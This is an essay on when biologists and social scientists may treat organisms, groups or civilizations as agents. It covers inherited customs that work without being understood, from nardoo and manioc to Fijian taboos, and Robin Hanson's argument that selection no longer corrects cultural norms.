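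Both results were surprising, but they do not prove that agential thinking was to blame. Rainey reached his hypothesis while still using the word "cheat", and no one can know whether he or anyone else would have reached it sooner without it. Veit admits that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats rather than thinking of them as agents. A biologist who had asked what the cells without glue could do for the group would also have been thinking agentially, and might have found the answer.

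Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a clearer mistake. Spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey. They seem to study and plan the route before they set off. Experiments showed that the spider instead chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, so explaining the detour by a plan would be wrong about how the spider works. But Dennett could accept this example, since he thinks that a rule can have a good rationale which the animal following it does not understand.

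The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks that critics of agential thinking pay too little attention to how biologists use it. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he explains that biologists often try to account for differences between species or individuals by predicting which version of a trait would be best in which circumstances, then testing the prediction. "Best" has no meaning until somebody specifies an agent and a goal, though the trait need not be perfect and the agent need not have a mind. Scientists use many other convenient fictions, such as perfectly straight lines and populations that include fractions of a rabbit. People are also unusually good at solving problems about agents, so they may notice things that they would miss in equations for gene frequencies.

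The choice of agent affects what a biologist predicts. Suppose a bird that gives an alarm call puts itself in danger but saves the rest of its flock. A biologist who treats the individual bird as the agent, with the goal of spreading its genes, would expect more calls in flocks of close relatives than in flocks of strangers. A biologist who treats the flock as the agent would expect calls in both. Gardner thinks a group can count as an agent only if there is little or no selection among its members, as in a group of clones.

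Gardner supports this with a mathematical result that R. A. Fisher published in 1930, which he takes to show that the individual organism is the agent and fitness is its goal. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, sides with Okasha and adds that a method's popularity among biologists does not prove that it helps them. Veit also thinks agential descriptions are safest when biologists already know what selection is acting on, and by then the descriptions do little more than summarize what is known.

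Gardner's defense seems right for the cases he has in mind, where biologists name an agent and a goal and then test a prediction that could fail. Few people who say what a culture or an economy wants have done this.

### Two effects that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot have reasons because nothing in it distinguishes one possible reason from another. He made this argument in "Why Pigs Don't Have Wings" (2007) and at greater length in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. In a frog's pond, the flies are also the small dark things that move, so a frog that catches one catches the other. Fodor asks whether selection favored catching flies or catching small dark moving things. The same frogs did both, so the number of offspring they left cannot settle the question. A breeder could prefer one description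 to the other because a breeder has a mind, which natural selection lacks. Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which effect a trait was selected for unless laws of selection settle it, and he did not think there were any such laws.

The usual reply to Fodor is that causes can distinguish between traits that occur together, which he thought only minds or laws could do. Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), describes a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through holes that get smaller toward the bottom. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of these happen to be green. The toy sorts out the green balls because they are small, so one of them would still fall through if someone painted it red. Fodor's answer to such examples was that selection acts on what happens, not on what would have happened. But the holes stop the large balls because those balls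 are too wide to fit, and the toy doesn't have to consider red balls for this to be true. Painting a small ball red is only a way to find out that size is the cause.

A food taboo is a harder case, because both of its effects may matter. Suppose the people of one island refuse to eat a kind of reef fish that often carries a toxin, while the people of the next island eat it. The refusal prevents illness, and it also shows who belongs to the island, where people are more willing to help those who belong. Every household that keeps the taboo gets both benefits.

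Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving up the fish lowers a household's growth by 2 percentage points per generation, because the household has less to eat, and that the two benefits together add 4 points. Households that keep the taboo then grow by 2 percent per generation. The island's history can show only this growth, and three different explanations fit it equally well. Their predictions differ only when one of the benefits disappears.

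| Benefit from avoiding illness | Benefit from showing membership | Growth with both benefits | Growth if the fish becomes harmless | Growth if the next island adopts the taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

If the taboo declines when the toxin disappears, as in the first row, it was spreading mainly because it prevented illness. If it keeps spreading without the toxin but declines when the next island adopts it, as in the second row, it was spreading mainly as a badge. In the third row, neither benefit is enough alone, so both effects together explain the taboo. The numbers are based on the assumption that the benefits add up. In practice they might not, since a taboo that requires no sacrifice may be a poor test of loyalty.

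An anthropologist could find out which row is right without an experiment, by comparing islands where the fish is toxic with islands where it is not, or by looking for a time when the neighbors changed their diet. Any fish could serve as a badge, so if islanders forbid toxic fish much more often than expected by chance, preventing illness has probably played a part.

An experiment that identifies what triggers a behavior may not explain why the behavior spread, as Okasha's discussion of plankton shows. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day and keep the light around them fairly constant. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that they respond to light. But the behavior probably spread because of something that varies with light, such as the danger from predators, and the lamps cannot show this. Similarly, a villager may avoid the fish because its smell disgusts her,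 but an experiment on her sense of smell would not explain why the taboo spread.

Part of Fodor's objection still holds. Because of the taboo, people swallow less toxin, so fewer fall ill and more of their children live. Okasha notes that convention partly determines which effect in such a chain is called the function. No experiment will show that the taboo is for preventing illness rather than for keeping children alive. Still, this is a much smaller problem than having no way to choose between preventing illness and showing membership.

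Fodor would also accept that the islanders can tell the effects apart. If the elders maintain the taboo because they want to know who is loyal, membership is the reason for it, but that reason belongs to the elders and is not free-floating.

### When a benefit explains a custom

Social scientists had argued about similar explanations long before Fodor. Some of them explained customs and institutions by the good they did for a society or for a class within it. Jon Elster thought that most of these explanations were worthless. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he sets out five conditions that a proper one would have to meet:

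1. The practice has a certain effect.
2. The effect is good for some group.
3. The people who follow the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognize that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going, through a causal loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions ensure that nobody has the reason in mind, so an explanation that meets all five comes very close to a free-floating rationale. Elster's complaint is that social scientists usually establish the first two and take the fifth for granted. Suppose that prejudice among workers makes it harder for them to organize, and so keeps wages low. This is good for employers, but it explains the prejudice only if the low wages somehow help to sustain it. Employers might, for instance, spend some of the money they save on newspapers that encourage it. (If they do this because they know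 that prejudice keeps wages low, the fourth condition fails and the explanation is a plot, which is at least a kind of explanation.)

For the island taboo, the loop would work through households. Those that eat the fish would lose more children, or other families would see how healthy the abstainers are and copy them. Elster took fairly seriously an economic example in which firms follow rules of thumb that happen to raise profits, though nobody has worked out why, and firms with good rules grow while the others fail. Even here, he doubted that competition works fast enough to keep up with a changing market.

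The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Elster was asking for too much. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) defends Marx's view that a society has the economic structure it does because that structure helps its productive power to grow. Cohen's explanation depends on a fact that is true before the structure or practice exists, which is that it *would* have the effect. The island acquires the taboo because it is the kind of place where such a taboo would prevent illness. This avoids making a later effect the cause of something earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed such backwards causation among the reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial.

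Cohen thought that someone can have good evidence for an explanation of this kind without knowing the mechanism. Before Darwin, naturalists could already see that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. They had good grounds for this because they had seen useful features in a great many animals, though they didn't yet know the mechanism. In social life, Cohen thought, the mechanism might be selection, deliberate planning or even self-deception, and historians could work it out afterward.

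Elster replied that a regular pattern can be misleading. Suppose that warm, shallow lagoons produce toxic fish and also feed large villages, and that large villages have priests who forbid all sorts of food. Islands with toxic fish would then tend to have taboos on eating them, but not because the taboos prevent illness. Cohen could answer that this problem is common in science and has a standard solution, which is to check whether large villages with safe fish also forbid eating them.

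Cohen is right that people can know that something works before they know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone found out how it relieves pain, but they had seen it work in thousands of patients and could compare them with patients who had not taken it. Cohen's method is reasonable where there are many cases to compare, as there might be with islands and taboos. Marx's theory is about whole economic systems, so there are far fewer cases, and the lack of a mechanism is a more serious weakness. A claim about a single global civilization has only one case, so somebody who says that the world has a certain institution because civilization benefits from it cannot use Cohen's method at all and would have to show the loop that Elster asks for.

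### Treating an organism as an agent, and evolution as one

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha tries to determine when agential thinking is legitimate. He separates two habits that are easy to confuse. One is treating an evolved organism as an agent, as when a botanist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, and the other is treating evolution as an agent, as when someone says that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines.

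Okasha thinks that the botanist's way of talking is often justified, but that talk of Mother Nature does more harm than good. Such talk suggests that selection looks ahead and steers living things toward perfection. Selection only favors whatever happens to do better in present conditions, and in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book, Wilson reports his conclusion that no general theory guarantees that this will maximize fitness. The philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended talk of Mother Nature, and Dennett used it often, though he was careful to add that she is nobody. People who write about culture are not always so careful. Someone who says "this company wants to keep its customers" is treating a product of cultural evolution as an agent, while someone who says "cultural evolution wants us to cooperate" is treating the process itself as one, and can make it sound as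 though the process cares what we do.

Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent is justified only when it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved "because of their contribution to a single overall goal", which in biology is usually fitness. He takes the idea from the philosophy of human action. A person whose motives constantly undermined each other, or who never kept to a plan for more than a minute, would be hard to understand as an agent.

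The condition fails in some flowering plants. Plants usually inherit their mitochondrial genes only through the seed, not through pollen. Pollen is therefore useless to these genes, and in some plants they prevent it from forming. One can say that the mitochondrial genes have the goal of preventing pollen, since this helps them spread. It would be misleading to ascribe that goal to the plant, because the plant is not acting as one agent in this case.

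Wilson argues that if a single trait that evolved for some other reason is enough to destroy unity of purpose, hardly any organism has it, because conflicts between genes are common. If a little disunity is allowed, he says, it is unclear how much is too much. He also points out that one could still treat the plant as an agent by saying that it tolerates its mitochondria. This is true, but a description that fits any behavior cannot be used to predict behavior. Okasha does not require perfect unity, and Veit reads him as saying that agency comes in degrees. On that reading, unity of purpose is also a matter of degree.

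The same scale applies to groups. In the interview with Carroll, Okasha compares a herd of buffalo with a colony of honeybees. The herd has a location and a total weight, but these follow from where the individual buffalo are and how much they weigh. In the colony, the queen reproduces while workers gather food, tend her young and defend the nest. A worker normally leaves no offspring, so her genes do well only if the colony does. Buffalo have no such arrangement, and each can have calves while the rest of the herd goes hungry.

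### A firm, a religion and a global civilization

Economists already treat firms, households and nations as agents. Veit observes that this works only when conflict among the members is small, which is roughly the same condition as in biology.

A firm comes nearest of the three examples to meeting the condition. It has one set of accounts, and if it runs out of money, all its departments close together. Employees depend on it for their wages. Managers can dismiss people who work against it and shut down divisions that lose money. Many firms also compete with each other, and some routines spread because the firms that used them made a profit. An observer who assumes that a bakery is trying to make money will correctly predict that it raises its prices when flour becomes more expensive.

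Even so, a firm is much less unified than a beehive. A sales director may want a larger department whether or not that is profitable, and a cashier can leave for a rival and be better off. Much of the unity a firm does have comes from owners and managers who have its goal in mind and write it into contracts. To that extent, the firm's reasons are those of particular people and are not free-floating.

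A religion is usually further down the scale. Different parts of it may have lasted for different reasons. A hymn may survive because it is easy to sing, a rule about marriage because it leads to large families, and a tithe because it pays the priests who preach it. These effects can conflict, as when a demand for celibacy produces devoted clergy but no children. Festivals and stories also pass from one religion to another and may outlive the one they came from, much as mitochondrial genes can do well while harming the plant. Religions differ widely. A monastery where the monks own nothing and obey an abbot may have more unity of purpose than many firms, whereas a world religion with a dozen rival branches has very little.

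A global civilization is the furthest from meeting the condition. Its states arm themselves against each other, its firms try to take each other's customers, and its religions compete for the same converts. Many of their most impressive traits, such as warships and advertising, exist because they helped one part of civilization beat another. No process has selected these traits for what they do for the whole, because a single worldwide civilization has no rivals. The same problem applies to the technium, Kevin Kelly's name for all technology taken as one self-reinforcing system.

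The parts of the world economy depend on each other, but this does not make it a unit with a shared goal. Foxes and rabbits are parts of one system, and foxes depend on rabbits for food, yet they do not share a goal. Dependence can give the parts a reason to cooperate, but it does not determine how they will divide the gains or whether they will fight over them.

Another possible argument that civilization aims at growth is that world output recovered after both world wars and went on growing. In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a definition that would support this, on which a goal-directed system can reach the same result by different routes and returns to its course when something disturbs it. Okasha objects that nobody has found a version of this definition that reliably excludes a marble in a bowl, which has no goal but rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it.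 He thinks the most promising way to separate real goals from mere tendencies is to look for something inside the system that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A central bank with an inflation target has this, since its staff compare the target with the actual rate and adjust interest rates. Civilization as a whole has nothing similar for growth, although many governments inside it do.

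A civilization could still be an agent in a very weak sense. Okasha calls something a minimal agent if it does things rather than merely having things happen to it, as when a rat moves its own paw instead of having an experimenter move it. Civilization does things in this sense, for example when it warms the atmosphere. But when Carroll asked whether a volcano would also count, Okasha said it might.

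A global civilization could still have an aim. In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization agreed to eradicate smallpox, and in 1980 they declared it gone. Countries that were otherwise enemies worked together for this one purpose, and the Soviet Union and the United States both supplied vaccine. People had proposed the goal, argued about it and voted for it, so no one had to infer it from the behavior of civilization.

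## Trusting inherited culture, and the evidence that it works without being understood

People often cannot explain the old customs they follow. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) disagreed with reformers, who have long treated this as a good reason to drop a custom. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that nobody invented rules such as keeping promises or respecting property with their full effects in mind. Groups adopted such rules for various reasons, some superstitious. The groups with useful rules then grew, because more of their children survived or because outsiders joined or copied them.

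An inherited rule may solve a problem that nobody ever stated. Hayek thought that no single mind could have worked out the solution, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, living and dead. So a reformer may fail to see the point of a rule only because one person knows so little. Hayek did not want people to obey every tradition. He thought they could criticize one rule at a time by asking how well it fits with the others they live by. He also wrote an essay explaining why he was not a conservative.

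In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people can live in deserts and on sea ice mainly because they copy each other's methods, including steps that look pointless. If skipping one step of a ten-step recipe causes harm that appears only years later, a learner who drops every step she cannot justify will probably end up worse off than one who copies them all. Henrich is less deferential about modern institutions. He thinks people are bad at designing them, and recommends letting several versions compete and keeping those that do best.

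Both men rely on the claim that practices can work even when the people who follow them do not understand them. They also assume that lasting practices usually benefit those people. This does not follow, because a custom can spread while harming the people who practise it. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim. Their results are easier to interpret if we distinguish knowing that a practice works from knowing how it works. Doctors, for example, knew that aspirin worked without knowing how. A cook who boils kidney beans because raw ones make people ill has her own reason, even if she has never heard of the protein responsible.

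### Nardoo, manioc and shark

Nardoo is an Australian fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek and lived largely on nardoo, which they had learned about from the local Yandruwandha people. They ate plenty of it and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King joined the Yandruwandha and survived.

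In 1994 John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed an explanation based on an enzyme in nardoo that destroys vitamin B1. A lack of this vitamin causes beriberi, a disease that brings weakness and eventually death. The Yandruwandha mixed the flour with a lot of water, baked cakes of it in hot ashes and used mussel shells to eat the thin paste. Water dilutes the enzyme and heat can break it down. Henrich suggests that the ash helped too, and that a shell, unlike a leaf, would not supply a substance the enzyme needs. The explorers seem to have missed some of these precautions, although hunger and scurvy may also have contributed to their deaths.

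The Yandruwandha cannot have known the chemistry, because nobody isolated vitamin B1 until 1926. It is unclear from the explorers' diaries whether they knew that badly prepared nardoo makes people weak. The case is therefore good evidence that the practice worked without knowledge of chemistry, but poor evidence that the cooks had no idea what it was for.

Manioc, also called cassava, is a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide when crushed. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the starch and fiber. They boil the liquid and leave the solids for about two days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate poisoning, but enough cyanide could remain to damage the nerves or the thyroid gland over many years. A cook who only boiled them would save hours every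 day and notice nothing wrong for a long time, so Henrich concludes that she could hardly have found the full method by her own trial and error.

Amazonian farmers know that bitter manioc is poisonous, and have separate names for the bitter and sweet kinds. Because the slow poisoning takes so long to appear, Henrich infers that they do not understand it, but asking them would give stronger evidence. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian method of processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some regions there. Henrich's comparison with Africa also needs care, because many outbreaks have followed droughts and wars, when hungry families cut short the soaking they normally did.

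The African case also shows a disadvantage of copying a technique without knowing why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on a good technique without understanding it, but argues that they will often need that understanding once conditions change. A family with half the usual water and half the usual time has to decide which steps it can shorten, and it can't work that out from the recipe alone.

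The best evidence about what people knew comes from Fiji, where Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied food taboos on Yasawa Island. Women there avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding, including sharks, moray eels and barracuda, which can carry a dangerous toxin. In 2010 the Henrichs estimated that the taboos reduced a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. When they asked women why they avoided these foods, many did not know, and others gave reasons such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. The women had learned the taboos from their mothers and grandmothers, and from older women respected for their knowledge.

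Here most women did not mention the protective effect, so if it explains the taboos, their rationale is free-floating in Dennett's sense. The evidence is limited, because the study covered a few villages and a woman who knew the real reason could have started the custom. The Henrichs also found taboos with no protective effect they could identify, so a Fijian woman who followed all the taboos without question would avoid some safe food as well as some poison.

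### A wheel that students improved

Nobody watched the Fijian taboos develop, so Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi created a small tradition in a laboratory. In their 2019 experiment, a wheel rolled down a sloping one-meter track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight with 12 possible positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin. Placing the weights unevenly can also help, because a wheel picks up speed faster at the start if its center of mass begins high and forward.

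The participants were students in Lille, arranged in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to build a fast wheel, then passed the last two designs and their results to the next student. Pay depended partly on how well that next student did. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of moving the weights inward, and the other five whether they understood the effect of the center of mass.

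In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to under 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 meters per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the possible gain. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

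Students in another 14 chains could also write down a theory for their successor. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 theories that students received, 15 were about moving the weights inward, 17 were about the center of mass, 6 covered both, and 18 covered neither.

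A half-right theory narrowed what the students tried. Those who had read about moving the weights inward mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood that effect better than students who had received no theory, but understood the center of mass worse. The reverse was true of those who had read about the center of mass. The gains and losses canceled out because only two factors mattered. The team expects such theories to do more harm with a bow, where many more factors matter.

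Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission, praises the experiment but doubts the conclusion people often draw from it. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he points out that "learners do not tinker at random." The students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel both slow to start and slow to roll. Derex and his colleagues agree that useful hunches sped up the search.

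The students also knew from the start that the wheel should go fast, and they saw a time after every attempt. A student who kept the faster of two designs had a reason for her choice, though she couldn't explain why that design was faster. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, concludes from experiments like this that technology can improve as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. But people must be able to tell which solutions succeeded. A student gets a result in half a minute, while a mother on Yasawa may never find out whether avoiding moray eel made any difference.

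### Technical reasoning and Hadza bows

François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment and reported in 2021 that, unlike in the original, understanding rose along with speed. They explain this by technical reasoning, the ability to work out how the physical properties of objects will affect each other. Such reasoning need not be conscious or put into words. They think a person who watches a toolmaker picks up an idea of what the tool is doing and can then improve the tool.

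*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) describes how these rival versions of the task have become a test of the larger dispute over whether technology needs causal understanding to accumulate. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* treats the dispute as unresolved. Both teams saw the wheels get faster, so they disagree only about what the students learned. Osiurak's result shows that the flat scores in the first experiment do not hold generally, but it does not show that understanding caused the improvement, because students who receive a good wheel may learn from it why it is good.

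Understanding probably matters most for simple tools. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015) reports an experiment in which people who had never made a basket could plan and build one, which suggests they could predict what their materials would do. Someone who finds a discarded basket may also be able to work out how it was made. This is much less likely for a tool whose workings are hard to see.

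The Hadza of Tanzania depend on hunting bows for food. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled Hadza bow makers about the trade-offs in making a bow, compared their answers with the mechanics of bows, and found in 2021 that the makers understood some trade-offs but not others. According to Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, boys start making bows as young as three and are expert by early adulthood. Hunters keep getting better at making bows as they age, but the older ones knew no more about the mechanics than the younger ones. The team also found no evidence that makers with more causal knowledge made better bows.

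A bow maker may therefore shape one part because he knows what it does, and another because bows have always had that shape. Only the second part has a free-floating rationale. Interviews may underestimate what he knows, however, because a man who can feel that a piece of wood is too stiff may have no answer to a general question about stiffness. Osiurak has this kind of wordless knowledge in mind. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) adds that the team planned to find out which parts of bow making go with causal knowledge, and how much of it people learn from experience, teaching or watching others.

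### Practices that seem to work

The anthropologist Manvir Singh, in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (2022), argues that people keep and pass on practices that seem to them to serve their goals, a process he calls subjective selection. It is subjective because the goals are people's own and because people have to judge for themselves what works. They judge spears fairly well but medicine badly, and for much of history they saw little value in washing their hands or boiling water.

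Singh's main example is shamanism, in which a specialist enters an altered state to deal with spirits, usually to heal someone or foretell the future. A review of hunter-gatherer religions found it in 29 of 33 societies, and it tends to return after governments or churches suppress it. Singh thinks it lasts because sick people and their families want some control over illness, and choose healers who seem to have unusual powers. Healers who fast, go into trances or undergo frightening initiations seem less like ordinary people, and so better able to deal with spirits. In field experiments on the Indonesian island of Siberut, Singh and Henrich found that Mentawai people inferred special powers from a shaman's self-denial. Some researchers think shamanism lasts because the ceremonies improve people's health or thinking, but Singh sees little evidence for this.

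One could test Singh's account against the idea that hidden benefits maintain a custom. If Singh is right, people will use a ceremony less when it seems less effective, even if its real effects are unchanged, and will abandon it for a rival that seems to work better. Their opinion of the ceremony should matter less if hidden benefits maintain it and people just copy whoever is healthy or respected. The Fijian taboos would be a good test. If women learned that shark does not give babies rough skin, but learned nothing about toxins, Singh's account predicts that many would start eating shark.

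On this account people have reasons for what they do, but some of those reasons are false. A father pays a shaman to cure his child, but the ceremony may exist because it is good at looking like a cure, which is not a reason the father would give. A free-floating rationale of this kind is no reason to defer to tradition. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and most of those patients would have been better off without it. A practice's survival is better evidence that it works when people can easily see the results, which is also when they least need to rely on tradition.

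Singh extended the theory to marriage, music and justice, and in July 2026 a journal published more than two dozen commentaries on the extended theory. One of them, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, objects that people also learn their goals from each other. A family may choose the caterer who will provide the most impressive funeral, but other people taught them to want an impressive funeral. Lewens argues that selection among copied practices is not needed to explain why those practices suit their purposes. He prefers explanations that combine selection with the ways people reshape what they learn.

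Galor, Klemp and Wainstock propose in *Cultural Evolution* (2026) that migration and economic change left many peoples with traditions that did not fit their new surroundings, which set off a new round of adaptation and selection. Using folklore, music and surveys of values, they found that societies differ more in culture when their ancestors lived in more different environments. This general pattern cannot show that any one custom helped the people who kept it. But if the theory is right, a tradition deserves less trust after its followers have moved or their way of life has changed.

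### Hanson's argument that selection has stopped correcting norms

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that cultural evolution made humanity successful but that people have since broken it. He calls the result cultural drift, a change in shared norms that selection no longer corrects. He makes this argument in *Our Big Oops* and, at more length, in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

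Hanson first distinguishes what people can change alone from what they can only change together. A cook can try a new recipe, and a firm can try a new way of keeping accounts, but one person cannot change the marriage laws or decide what earns respect. Hanson compares such shared norms to the features that all members of a species must have to breed with each other. These norms cannot vary much within a group, so selection can improve them only if there are many groups and some do better than others. For example, selling organs is legal only in Iran, so if it is a good idea, the rest of the world has only one case to learn from.

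Hanson then argues that selection among whole cultures works only if there are enough cultures, bad norms have serious consequences, and neither the environment nor the norms change too fast. He compares this to driving on a winding road, where a driver can stay on the road at low speed with good brakes but will crash if the car is too fast, the road too bumpy and the steering too loose.

He says all four conditions were good in 1700. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand members. War, famine and disease were common, so a village that adopted harmful customs might soon disappear and its neighbors take over the land. The population doubled about once every thousand years, and peasants tried to do things as their parents had.

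Since then, governments have merged the villages into a couple of hundred nations, whose elites have come to resemble each other. Hanson describes them as a single world culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of peace, wealth and medicine. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms on purpose. He concludes that shared norms are drifting away from what helps a culture last. Technology and business methods are not drifting in this way, because people can still vary them separately.

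Some invented numbers show why the number of cultures matters. Suppose each culture has a 10 percent chance per century of adopting a ruinous norm. With 100,000 independent cultures, about 10,000 adopt one in the first century, and the other 90,000 can replace them. A single culture's chance of avoiding ruin for ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The calculation assumes that a culture never notices and corrects its mistake, and many of Hanson's critics disagree with him on this point.

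Hanson thinks norms can drift at random or in a predictable direction. Farming societies had to train people out of habits that came naturally to their foraging ancestors, and he suspects that rich societies are now returning to those habits. He expects this to bring more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and childbearing.

His evidence that selection among groups matters more than selection within them is indirect. He cites research showing that more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few large ones, but reefs and industries are not much like civilizations. Henrich's field cases do not help him much either, because Fijian women learn taboos from older women they respect, so a taboo can spread without any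 village dying out.

If Hanson is right, Hayek's argument supports fewer of today's norms than it may seem to. Norms about retirement, schooling or the right age to marry may have changed completely within a century, and no process has tested them for long. Anyone who defers to tradition would have to choose between these norms and those of their great-grandparents, which survived testing, but under conditions that no longer exist.

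### Birth rates

Hanson came to the subject through falling birth rates, and they are still his main example. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The world average has fallen from about five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1. South Korea recorded 0.72 in 2023. At that rate, 100 people would have about 34 children and 12 grandchildren.

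Hanson found about half a dozen cultural trends that reduce births, such as longer schooling and more demanding ideas of what parents owe their children. Because so many trends push in the same direction, he decided that something must have gone wrong with the process that produces norms. But their shared direction is a problem for part of his theory, because random drift should make some trends raise the birth rate. A return to foraging habits would explain the direction of the change but not its size, because women among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, had between four and five children each. Contraception, higher wages for women and the survival of nearly all children could explain both the direction and the size, with no failure of selection.

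Hanson also predicts what will happen if the trends continue. Groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, who live somewhat apart from the wider society, double in number about every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. To reach 8 billion, they would have to multiply by 20,000, which would take a little over 14 doublings, or about 290 years. Hanson points out that Christians grew this fast for three centuries in the Roman Empire. But if the doubling time rose to forty years because more children left or families became smaller, it would take nearly six centuries. Hanson calls his prediction a straightforward projection, a phrase he says he chose to admit how naive it is. He still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

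Before then he expects innovation to stop, since fewer people will have fewer ideas. He relies on models like one by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If knowledge now raises incomes by a rate g each year, and the population shrinks at a rate η, the total growth still to come, measured in logarithms, is

∫₀^∞ g e^(−ηt) dt = g/η.

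If both rates are 1 percent per year, this equals 1, so incomes would rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and then level off. Growth fades over a century or two without reversing.

Jones says his results are not a forecast. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, calls innovation the weakest part of the argument, because inventions have been so unevenly spread across history that population can hardly be the main cause. The essay cites Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics, but he accepts that AI could keep innovation going if it becomes cheap and capable enough in time. AI systems now do a growing share of research, which makes a long halt in innovation much less likely than it seemed when Jones wrote.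 Hanson adds that AI would not by itself stop norms from drifting.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy would be to restore the conditions of 1700, either by splitting the world into many small, closed societies or by making it poor, violent and sick again. Hanson discusses both and recommends neither, since the first would slow innovation and the second would be terrible. Milder versions are hard to carry out because, as the interviewer notes in an essay, the children of unusual communities usually join the surrounding culture unless the community is so closed that most people would call it a cult.

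Hanson would prefer to replace accidental selection with deliberate steering. Firms could learn to manage their own cultures, and governments could then apply what the firms had learned. He would also like better governments, perhaps through futarchy, his proposal to let voters choose the goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. People would also have to care more about whether their culture lasts. Few people care about this now, so he suggests goals that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people live in space.

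He also favors letting markets run more of life, including government and the raising of children, because firms still compete and fail. For example, investors might pay parents to raise children who will earn a lot. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people who refuse this for themselves will accept it for AI, so that competition can produce AI cultures that last. He therefore worries about laws that would try to align AI by tying it to human culture. Readers immediately objected that the best-adapted AI culture might have no place for people.

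These remedies are in tension with the case for deferring to inherited culture. Hayek warned against planners who think they understand a society well enough to redesign it. Hanson shares Hayek's doubts about such reasoning, yet a program to measure culture and change people's values is planning on a very large scale. Futarchy and private government also lack the long record of survival that inherited customs have. Hanson could answer that markets use the knowledge of many people, as Hayek wanted, and that leaving culture alone is no longer safe.

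### Objections to Hanson

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal society that has too few children, selection is working as it always has. The losses Hanson mentions, such as centuries of decline and a less liberal world, are bad by the standards of the culture that would disappear. The essay suggests that he could leave out the theory of evolution and say that people who value liberalism should worry about birth rates.

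Hanson replied that this is his point. Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by a Christian one, and looking at a culture from outside can reveal threats that its members overlook. He claims only that anyone who wants something to last must attach it to a way of life that lasts, not that whatever survived was good. This is a fair answer to the charge that he treats past selection as a guide to the good. It is a weaker defense of his remedies, which require people to change their values so that their culture will survive. A person who wants to preserve equality between men and women gains nothing from a future in which her society thrives because it gave up that equality. She would need to know which values have to change, and the theory of drift does not identify them.

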